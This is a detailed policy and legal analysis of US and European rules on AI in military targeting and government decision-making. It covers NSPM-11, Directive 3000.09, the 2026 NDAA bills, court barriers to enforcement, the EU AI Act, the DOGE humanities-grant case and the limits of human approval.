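In October 2024, President Biden issued the main rules for AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), known as NSM-25, directed agencies to use AI while protecting human rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety. A companion framework prohibited some uses and set minimum practices, such as risk assessments and testing, for other high-impact uses. An agency's chief AI officer could waive those practices in writing.

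President Trump replaced these rules on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. It says earlier administrations slowed adoption through "undue bureaucracy".

| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Adoption with safeguards | Faster adoption and fewer barriers to deployment |
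| Lethal force | No use of AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained, responsible staff | No specific rule; commanders remain accountable, and the Pentagon must update its directive on autonomous weapons |
| Nuclear weapons | No removal of the human from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | No mention |
| Surveillance and speech | No tracking of people solely because they exercise constitutional rights; no unlawful suppression of speech | No censorship of free speech, ideological bias, or unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
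| Risk management | Minimum practices for high-impact uses, with written waivers | Testing of systems; the detailed rules left to a later governance policy |
| Secret part | Classified annex | Classified annex |

The largest loss is the rule on casualty estimates, because it applied directly to software that helps choose targets. The rule was not strong, since an agency could satisfy it with its own tests and staff, but NSPM-11 has no equivalent. NSPM-11 does ban "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but other law already forbids that. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the US privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of "lip service" to constitutional rights.

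NSPM-11 retains the principle that people answer for what AI does. Commanders and agency heads are to remain "responsible and accountable" at every level for respecting civil liberties and privacy. The clause doesn't create an offence or name anyone to investigate a breach, and like most such memoranda, NSPM-11 gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Its terms for suppliers are more concrete and are meant to stop any company from disabling or restricting a system that US forces depend on.

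Much therefore depends on two documents that NSPM-11 ordered within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The Pentagon was to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for the most sensitive government networks, were to issue the governance policy, including reporting requirements. There was no public sign of either document by early December, but officials may have issued one or both without publishing them. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, but not to tell the public. For now, outsiders can judge only the 2023 version of the directive.

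### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the most detailed US rule on autonomous weapons. It requires designers of weapons with autonomous functions to ensure that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not require a human to approve every strike, though people often think it does. It also doesn't ban any type of weapon.

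Its main safeguard is a review by three senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development. The system needs a second approval before the forces receive it, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the intended targets triggers a new review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but not the accompanying legal review.

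Several kinds of weapon do not need senior approval, including semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects such as missiles. These exemptions make sense where a missile could hit a ship before an operator decides whether to fire.

The complete exclusions matter more here. The directive does not cover systems "that are not weapon systems" or cyber capabilities, even when an autonomous program could destroy a foreign hospital's records. Maven proposes targets but does not release a weapon, so it appears to fall within the first of these exclusions. A Tomahawk fired at a site a person has approved is a guided weapon with a human-selected target. Neither the software nor the missile used at Minab would therefore have needed senior review, although they were used together in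 a strike based on an outdated database entry.

This boundary made more sense when the main worry was a weapon that chose its own targets. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that updating the definitions would be enough. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), which the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote for government contractors, warns that the rewrite might radically change the US approach to warfare with AI.

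The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which guides how staffs choose what to attack, gives the clearest hint of its direction. The Pentagon approved a revised version in April without announcing it. Bloomberg journalists reviewed the revision, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried their report in June. A chapter on the future predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It also says that reliance on AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not include those guidelines.

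In response, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be current practice, but the 2023 directive requires less. The 2026 targeting doctrine is not classified, but the latest version available to the public dates from 2018.

### The bills of 2026

Members of Congress introduced several bills on military AI in the late spring of 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats, introduced one on 8 June, and that the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted most of it into the draft NDAA for fiscal year 2027. The draft, which the committee finished two days later, also included large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

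Section 1647 of U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would make it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, with appropriate human oversight. It would also write three prohibitions into permanent law, each subject to exceptions in other statutes.

The firmest prohibition would bar the defence secretary from using AI "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This would replace a statement of policy with a ban, but the ban would cover less than the 2024 framework, which also protected the human role in actions that inform the president's decision. The committee left out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

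The surveillance provision would bar the secretary from using AI to monitor, profile or target people in the United States, or to analyse information about them, in ways the Constitution does not permit. It exempts anything done "in accordance with applicable provisions of law", so it appears to forbid little, if anything, that existing law allows. The Arms Control Association notes that other Democratic proposals were more specific.

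The bill's ban on lethal force applies to autonomous weapons used "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase borrowed from the directive and the least precise in it. The bill tries to define the phrase by sorting weapons into two levels, but the levels are based on how much a failure would endanger human life and don't specify what a person must know or do before a weapon fires. Other clauses are more helpful because they call for supervision, a way to stop an attack and records of how the system selected targets, though only "to the maximum extent practicable".

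Section 1647 has no waiver clause, but its ten exceptions exempt some systems from the reviews and other duties. Under a rule of construction, the section is also not to be interpreted as preventing rapid deployment of AI "in a national security crisis" or war. A secretary who wanted to skip a review during the war with Iran could have cited that rule, which, unlike the directive's waiver, does not require anyone to sign for the decision.

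| Question | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee text (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | The Pentagon | Congress |
| Who reviews an autonomous weapon? | Three senior officials, before development and again before fielding | One under secretary or another official the secretary picks, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at both points |
| How long does approval last? | Until the system changes substantially | Three years, and similar variants share it |
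| Does it cover target-recommendation systems? | No, if they are not weapon systems | Yes, for some tasks in lethal targeting, but the exceptions cast doubt on this |
| Does it cover cyber capabilities? | No | Not if officials reasonably judge them non-lethal |
| What happens in an emergency? | The deputy secretary can waive senior review | No waiver, but broad language protects rapid deployment |

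The extension to target-recommendation systems is the most important change, but the drafting puts it at risk. The section covers AI that supports validating a target, deciding to engage it, and planning the shot. It does not list proposing the target, so a contractor could argue that the law doesn't cover software that only proposes targets. The exceptions also remove "systems that are not weapon systems" from the review, and Maven arguably fits that description. Congress could fix both problems by changing a few words.

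The drafting may also leave ordinary surveillance software outside the surveillance ban. The section's requirements apply only to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting, and a court or Pentagon lawyer could count the prohibitions among those requirements.

Under the bill, testing would fall largely to the Pentagon's operational test office, adding to its work. The administration's latest budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

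The House Armed Services Committee, concerned that AI might generate target lists or operational plans, proposed extending the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. That would cover the nomination of targets, which the Senate list omits. The relevant section of the subcommittee draft published by the committee is called "Update of Policy", which suggests that the Pentagon would write the actual limits, whereas the Senate text puts more of them in the statute. Both chambers propose a system for reporting AI incidents, and a House amendment would test ways to prove which person authorised a consequential action.

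None of this was law in early December 2026. Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reported in July that the House had approved its version mainly along party lines. MeriTalk reported that a motion to reconsider was pending in the Senate and nothing further had happened. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as "uncertain and politically complicated", because Democrats had won both chambers and Republicans had only weeks left in control. The parties also disagreed over the defence budget and how to respond to possible new military action against Iran.

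Senator Tim Kaine told Defense Daily that month that he expected the NDAA and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time". Even the chambers' plans for a new command for autonomous systems were in doubt in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before it ends on 3 January, the prohibitions lapse and the next Congress must start again.

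### Why courts seldom enforce the limits

Someone who sues the US government must first show standing, meaning a concrete injury that the government caused and a court can remedy. Secrecy makes this difficult. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists lacked standing to challenge a surveillance law because they could not show that the government was intercepting their calls. Under the political question doctrine, judges also decline to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and a judge may dismiss a case that cannot continue without that evidence.

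*Al-Aulaqi v. Obama* (2010) is the leading example of an attempt to stop a killing beforehand. Nasser al-Aulaqi asked a federal court in Washington to protect his son Anwar, a US citizen and al-Qaeda propagandist in Yemen who was reportedly on a kill list. Judge John Bates dismissed the case. He held that the father had no standing to assert his son's rights and that the choice of a military target abroad was a political question, so he did not need to rule on the government's state secrets claim. He called it "unsettling" that a president could decide to kill a citizen abroad without judicial review. A US drone killed Anwar al-Aulaqi in September 2011. When the family later sued for damages, another judge held that the law gave them no remedy.

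The case of Bilal Abdul Kareem shows how these obstacles can arise one after another. Kareem, an American journalist, said that he had narrowly escaped five air strikes in Syria in 2016 and that the United States had put him on a target list. He and a fellow journalist suggested that software analysing communications data might have marked them as militants. In 2018 a judge let Kareem's claim proceed, because a citizen has a right to due process before the government kills him. The government then claimed that whether he was a target was a state secret, and the judge dismissed the case in 2019. In 2021 the appeals court dismissed it for lack of standing instead. It found that Kareem had not plausibly shown that the strikes were American or aimed at him, though the government held evidence that could have settled both points.

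Relatives who sue after a strike fare no better. In August 2012, a US drone attack in the Yemeni village of Khashamir killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda, and Waleed bin Ali Jaber, a policeman. In *Jaber v. United States*, their family asked only for a declaration that the strike was unlawful. The federal appeals court in Washington refused in 2017 because judges would have had to second-guess the executive's choice of target. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the decision, called congressional oversight "a joke" in a separate opinion.

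Judges have sound reasons not to direct a battle, since they lack the military intelligence, the expertise and often the time. Those reasons are weaker when a family asks, years later, whether an attack was lawful. A ruling then could not endanger the operation, and military courts apply the same law to individual soldiers. Under the current doctrine, a court faced with a claim over AI would probably never consider what the software recommended or whether anyone checked it. Claims for money face a further barrier, because the main US law on suing the government excludes claims that arise abroad and claims from combat in wartime.

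The Jaber family also sued in Germany, where a relay station at the US air base in Ramstein passes signals between drones and their pilots. A regional court ruled partly in their favour in 2019 and told the German government to do more to make sure that US drone operations using the base complied with international law. A higher court reversed that ruling the next year, and in July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the family's complaint.

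The constitutional court did review the substance, and held that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if there is a sufficient link to German state authority and a serious danger that another state will systematically violate the international law that protects life. It did not find such a danger here, partly because it gave the German government wide latitude to accept the American view of who is a lawful target. The test could matter for AI, because a known and uncorrected error rate in a targeting system is closer to a systematic violation than a single bad strike. But a plaintiff would need evidence of that error rate, and the United States would hold that evidence.

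### Is existing law enough?

Those who think existing law is enough can point out that the law of armed conflict has covered aircraft, missiles and drones without a new treaty for each. Its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already forbid the worst uses of AI, and they apply to whoever gives the instruction. Detailed rules can also become outdated. If a ban depends on whether software is "autonomous", a supplier can add a confirmation button and claim an exemption. They can also point out that the known failure at Minab was an outdated record, which existing law already required the planners to check if they could.

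The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps develop the law of war, disagrees. Since 2021 it has called for new binding rules, including bans on autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people. It is concerned that the present rules depend on human judgement about a particular attack, while an autonomous weapon can apply a general description of a target hours later, in circumstances nobody foresaw.

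Governments moved slightly towards that position on 21 November 2026, when they agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva, after 13 years of discussion, to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States wanted a slower path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. A text confined to autonomous weapons might not cover target-recommendation systems.

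The argument that existing law is enough is persuasive on what makes a strike unlawful, but much weaker on what officials must do before they rely on software. The US rules on testing and review mostly leave out systems that propose targets, and the executive can rewrite those rules in private. A statute could close that gap without changing the law of war if it explicitly named target nomination and its main prohibition did not depend on the word "appropriate".

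## What law governs civilian agencies' instructions?

Civilian agencies are subject to more law than armed forces are, and judges are much more willing to enforce it. Most of this law is older than AI and applies whatever tools an official uses. Newer rules written for AI require testing and supervision, but they have broad exceptions and often give the people affected few rights they can enforce themselves.

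### Authority, reasons and a hearing

An agency has only the powers the law gives it. A program can exceed those powers thousands of times if its settings contain a rule the legislature never made, as Robodebt's did with income averaging. Legal authority also belongs to particular officials. Congress gave the power over humanities grants to the endowment's chairperson, who must normally wait for advice from a council of private citizens before deciding on an application. DOGE staff used ChatGPT to sort the grants, and the federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) held in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that they had made the decisive choices without any statutory power to do so. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that DOGE itself put the acting chairman's signature on the termination letter.

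Agencies must also give reasons. US courts set aside a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored relevant facts or failed to explain its choice, and they judge it by the reasons the agency had at the time, not ones its lawyers thought of later. Language models make this rule easier to evade, because they can produce a plausible reason for almost any outcome in seconds. CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"* reports that DOGE staff admitted they had not examined any applications, and that they used ChatGPT to help come up with rationales. They did not tell it what they meant by diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The grants they labelled as DEI included one for an anthology of Holocaust fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union.

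The people who lost grants learned even less. The endowment told them in a form letter that the grant "no longer effectuates the agency's needs and priorities", which gave them no specific reason to dispute. An appeals court order quotes the letter in *Thakur v. Trump*, a case brought by University of California researchers.

Besides finding a lack of authority, McMahon held on 7 May 2026 that the terminations discriminated by viewpoint, in breach of the First Amendment, and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The government had argued that any classification by viewpoint was done by ChatGPT. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) quotes the reply that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". If other courts follow this reasoning, officials will not be able to avoid liability by blaming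 the software they chose. The government appealed in July, so the ruling may not stand.

The third general limit is due process, which usually entitles people to notice and a hearing before the government takes something from them. The Supreme Court required a hearing before welfare payments stopped in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, but later held in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) that disability benefits could stop before a hearing. Courts now weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how much additional procedure would reduce it, and the cost to the government. An untested program that makes many mistakes strengthens the case for a prior hearing, but claimants can use that argument only if they can find out the error rate.

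Automation can make notice worthless, as it did at Michigan's unemployment agency. From 2013 to 2015, the agency's MiDAS system accused about 40,000 people of fraud. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many of them no longer checked, gave them ten days to answer, and treated silence as grounds for finding fraud. The state then seized wages and tax refunds. When the state later reviewed about 22,000 findings that the software had made alone, it determined that 93% were wrong. In 2019, a federal appeals court held that the accused had a clearly established right to proper notice and a chance to respond before the state took their property.

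### US rules on high-impact AI

The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025), known as M-25-21, is the main US rule on AI in civilian agencies. The White House Office of Management and Budget issued it in April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memo lists uses presumed to be high-impact, including benefits decisions, fraud detection, immigration risk assessments and the identification of criminal suspects. It does not list cancelling contracts or research grants, though either might meet the general definition.

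An agency must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

- test the system before using it
- write an impact assessment
- monitor the system for harm
- train its operators
- provide human oversight
- offer human review and an appeal, "when appropriate"
- take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate

Of the required practices, the impact assessment is probably the most useful to an outside investigator. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system must comment on the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had a year to document the required practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

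An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system by finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to rights or safety, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, must recertify the waiver every year, and must report it to the budget office within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as law and policy allow. But no one outside the agency has to consent, and the same officer is responsible for promoting AI adoption. A small, short pilot can also skip these practices if the chief AI officer certifies it.

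The memo does not cover national security systems, and its high-impact rules do not bind the intelligence agencies. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not cover Robodebt's arithmetic. An official can argue that the high-impact rules do not apply because a model only informed a decision and was not its "principal basis". None of the seven practices requires a delay before a decision takes effect, even when the harm would be irreversible.

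*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) points out that M-25-21 dropped the requirements, in the 2024 memo it replaced, that agencies tell people about the use of AI and let them opt out. It also cites an earlier review that checked public records for evidence that agencies had carried out 45 federal AI requirements, and could verify fewer than 40% of them. Agencies may have carried out more, since they can comply without publishing proof, but outsiders had no way to know.

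### When notice is not a right

That study focuses mainly on North Carolina, whose government has written unusually detailed rules for its own AI. Gaikwad and colleagues read 49 governance documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina, and interviewed nine members of the council that advises the state on AI. For each rule, they asked whether it only placed a duty on an agency or also gave the affected person something to invoke.

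The state's Responsible Use Framework, in effect since August 2025, says that an agency "shall provide notice" to people whom its AI may affect, but also that the framework creates no right enforceable against the state. If an agency uses AI to cut someone's benefits and doesn't disclose that it did, it has violated the framework, but the person has no claim under it. The researchers found no rule in effect that created a specific right to challenge or correct a state decision made with AI.

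Under ordinary law, someone in North Carolina who loses public assistance can still appeal, first at a county hearing, then at a state hearing, then in court, and can see the case file. The missing notice weakens those appeals, because claimants who do not know that software was involved have little reason to ask whether it made a mistake.

Some council members blamed limited staff. The researchers add that a governor can order agencies to list their systems, but only the legislature can create a right to sue. The state's July 2026 roadmap recommends telling benefits claimants about AI by March 2027, so the gap may narrow. Nine interviews are limited evidence of why officials acted as they did. The finding about rights is firmer because it depends on the wording of the rules. A legislature could turn the duty into a right by providing that a decision made without the required notice is void.

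### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives affected people more protection. The uses it treats as high-risk include deciding on public benefits, examining asylum claims and assessing evidence in criminal cases, with some exceptions for minor preparatory tasks. A public body that uses a high-risk system must assign competent people with real authority to oversee it, and must suspend its use if it poses a serious risk. Before first use, the body must usually assess whose fundamental rights the system could harm and what it will do if that happens. It must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Anyone seriously harmed by a decision can demand an explanation of the system's role.

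Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law often called the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, partly because technical standards were not ready. Systems already in use when the duties take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency that introduced a high-risk system now could run it unchanged for more than three and a half years before the duties applied. The Act's bans, such as the one on some kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

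The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a government agency or a contractor. If the police also use an intelligence service's system to investigate ordinary crime, the Act covers that use. But the agency is the first to describe its own purpose, and if the use is secret, nobody in a position to dispute that description may ever learn of it.

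The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It calls for governments to keep records that let people contest decisions and to give people an effective way to complain. It excludes national defence and lets governments exempt national security activities, though these must still comply with international law. The United States signed it in 2024 but has not ratified it.

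### Automated decisions and the SyRI judgment

European data protection law already covers some of what the AI Act will cover later. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The rule applies to simple arithmetic as well as AI, so it could cover a European version of Robodebt. A legislature can authorise fully automated decisions, but it must provide suitable safeguards. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left these rules in place.

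The word "solely" in Article 22 gives agencies a reason to add a token human step. In 2023, the EU's highest court made it harder to avoid the article this way, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding. By the same logic, a benefits agency could not avoid Article 22 just by having a clerk confirm whatever the software proposed.

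The best-known European judgment on government risk scoring relied on human rights law instead. SyRI, a Dutch system, linked records on work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts to flag people for fraud investigation, and authorities used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation authorising it violated the right to private life. The state had refused to reveal the risk model, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but they could not verify how the model worked or rule out discrimination. The state also did not automatically tell people it had flagged them.

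The court declared that the legislation had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal. Dutch law allowed campaign groups to bring the case in the general interest, so they did not have to find someone who could prove they had been wrongly flagged. This avoided the standing problem that ends many US cases about secret programmes. But the judgment removed only one system. In the same period, Dutch tax officials wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits, relying partly on a separate risk model.

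### Stopping a decision in time

A judge can halt an action before a case is over. In the United States, a temporary restraining order can do this for a couple of weeks while the judge hears both sides. A preliminary injunction can last until the final judgment, but the claimant must show a likelihood of winning and of suffering irreparable harm in the meantime. Federal judges can also postpone the date on which an agency's decision takes effect. In 2017, an Arkansas judge temporarily stopped the state from using an algorithm to cut several disabled people's hours of home care. The state supreme court upheld the order, so those people kept their care during the lawsuit.

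In Germany, an order suspending an administrative decision is often unnecessary because an objection normally suspends the decision automatically. This protection does not extend to many cuts to the main means-tested benefit for jobseekers, where people may need it most.

A decision that affects thousands of people is harder to stop. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions that protect everyone, including people outside the lawsuit. Victims of a mass decision may therefore need a class action, in which a few people sue for the whole group. The humanities grantees used one. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Blocked From Canceling Grants at Humanities Endowment* (2025) reports that McMahon found in July 2025 that the grantees would suffer irreparable harm. She granted the Authors Guild's motion but not a similar one from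 the American Council of Learned Societies.

That order suspended the terminations and stopped the endowment from giving the money to anyone else, so that it could still be recovered. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* explains that the judge did not directly order payment, believing that only the Court of Federal Claims, which specialises in money claims against the government, could do so. Sixteen weeks after the cancellations, the grantees still had no guarantee of being paid.

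Courts can also order officials to preserve records. In March 2025, a federal judge told several US agencies to keep messages from a Signal chat in which senior officials had discussed strikes on Yemen. Some of the messages were set to delete automatically. The CIA later told the court that its director's account no longer contained substantive messages from the chat. A preservation order only works if it comes before the deletion, and getting one in time is difficult if nobody outside knows the record exists.

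Even when records survive, getting them can take months. In the grants case, the government first produced only 23 documents from the endowment to explain about 1,400 terminations. In December 2025, Judge McMahon ordered it to hand over DOGE's records, including the shared spreadsheet that staff used for the review. The government produced about 3,700 documents in January, and in February she ordered it to release another 96 that it had withheld.

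### A batch of 10,000 cancellations

A waiting period can give people and courts time to act. Suppose an agency's program selects 10,000 people to lose benefits of $500 a month, 500 of them (5%) wrongly. Within 30 days, 200 of those 500 object. The other 300 do not, perhaps because they do not understand the agency's letter.

| | Cancellations take effect at once | Cancellations take effect after 30 days |
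|---|---|---|
| First day | 10,000 people lose that month's payment, 500 of them wrongly | 10,000 people get a letter and their usual payment |
| By day 30 | 200 of the 500 are waiting for an appeal | The agency has checked the objections and kept those 200 on benefits; the other 300 are about to lose theirs |
| If a court suspends the batch on day 20 | The 500 have already missed a payment | Nobody has missed a payment |
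| Money in the first month | The agency saves $4.75 million correctly and $250,000 wrongly | The agency saves nothing |

The waiting period costs the government $4.75 million in payments to people who are no longer entitled to them, less whatever it can recover. If it helps only the 200 who object, the cost is $23,750 for each person protected, or nearly four years of benefits. At that cost, waiting is hard to justify unless a missed payment could lead people to lose their homes or medical care.

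The result is much better if the agency treats the objections as a warning and halts the whole batch, which protects all 500 people at $9,500 each. The cost per person also falls quickly as the error rate rises. If the program were wrong about 20% of the people, halting the batch would protect 2,000 of them at $2,000 each.

The agency could do better still by checking a random sample of 200 cases before sending any letters. At a 5% error rate, it would expect to find ten mistakes, and the chance of finding none would be roughly 1 in 30,000. But a reviewer would find only the mistakes that are recognisable from the file. A waiting period also gives recipients time to report mistakes that only they can see, such as a job that belongs to someone else with the same name. An agency should therefore check a sample first and then wait, and the wait should be longest where people depend on the payment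 to live.

### What courts cannot restore

The grantees won almost completely in May 2026. McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations and ordered it to withdraw the letters, but the order did not require immediate payment.

By then, much of the time the grants were meant to pay for had passed. A court can award money for that loss, but it cannot restore the time. Five of the individual plaintiffs had one-year grants, and four of those grant periods ended before the ruling. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who was writing a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade, reached the end of her grant period a week before the ruling. Kadetsky alleges that the endowment had required a year's leave from a university job to do the work. Lee Jasperse lost a fellowship at the Massachusetts Historical Society because it depended on $30,000 from the endowment.

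## Does human approval prevent wrongful actions?

Human approval stops some wrongful actions, but it works much less well when the approver is rushed, sees only what the software shows, or has little reason to disagree with it. The approver is often the last person who can prevent irreversible harm before a case reaches any court.

### Three kinds of approval

In the strictest arrangement, a person approves each action separately, such as when a commander approves a single strike or a caseworker signs a decision to stop one person's benefit.

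Under category approval, someone sets conditions in advance and the system acts within them. *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by the retired US general Eric Wesley and the defence-technology executive Aaron Poynton, gives the example of a commander who authorises an autonomous weapon system to attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour, inside set boundaries, with a minimum confidence level and a way to abort. The Israeli army's reported blanket approval of Lavender's lists and the Australian cabinet's approval of Robodebt were also category approvals. The breadth of the category matters a great deal, because a commander can find out who is near one formation of tanks before approving an attack on it, but not who will be near every tank of a given model, wherever the weapon finds it.

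The loosest arrangement is supervision, in which a person watches the system and can stop it. This depends on the person noticing trouble early enough. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in the United States. The operator could have stopped the car at any time, but The Parliament Magazine reports that the car alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. It had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for the operator to become complacent.

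Officials can describe any of these as human oversight, so a law that requires oversight without specifying the kind lets an agency choose the cheapest.

### What an approver needs

In 2004 Nick Ellison, a US Army squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. Ellison made eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and ordered the soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Military Times reports that a congressional commission opened its September 2026 hearing on military AI with this story. Ellison had very little time, but could see the man's panic, which no target list would have contained, and had the authority to stop the soldiers from firing.

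An approver who works from a screen needs information that is independent of the system's sources. At Minab, an hour spent rereading the outdated database entry would only have confirmed the mistake, but a few minutes with a recent satellite image might have exposed it.

Training matters because AI fails in unfamiliar ways. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the hearing that a small change in a statistical system's input can greatly change its output. Someone used to ordinary software may not expect this, and may trust a system in new conditions because it worked well in slightly different ones.

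An approver needs real as well as formal authority, and must be able to refuse without damaging their career. The signature that DOGE put on the letter terminating the humanities grants was only a formal approval. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

### How long each target gets

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. A single reviewer working without a break would have had at most about 86 seconds for each target. Reviewing each one for 30 minutes would have taken more than 500 person-hours.

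| Reviewers for 1,000 targets in a day | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| One person, working 24 hours without a break | 86 seconds |
| 20 people, working 12 hours each | About 14 minutes |
| 63 people, working 8 hours each | About 30 minutes |
| 125 people, working 8 hours each, with two reviewing every target separately | 30 minutes from each reviewer |

These figures assume that reviewers do nothing else, split the work evenly, and complete every review on the day of the strike. The actual staffing is not public. Planners may have examined many of the targets weeks earlier, which would have left more time than the table shows.

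The row for 20 people has some basis in practice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a US Army unit in which 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000 support staff. Most of the 2,000 were probably not reviewing targets, but some could have noticed a mistake in passing. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute similarly argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that conventional planning brings together many people with different expertise who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan.

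The one person left on Central Command's civilian-harm team could have given half-hour reviews to 16 targets in an eight-hour shift. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would take 63 people, which is not many for an armed force that can hit that number. The shortage of time was therefore at least partly a result of decisions about staffing and pace.

### Deference to a machine's advice

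Automation bias is undue deference to a machine's advice. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment on this bias by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The drop was smaller but still large among very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the experiment tested trust in supposed AI advice rather than any real product.

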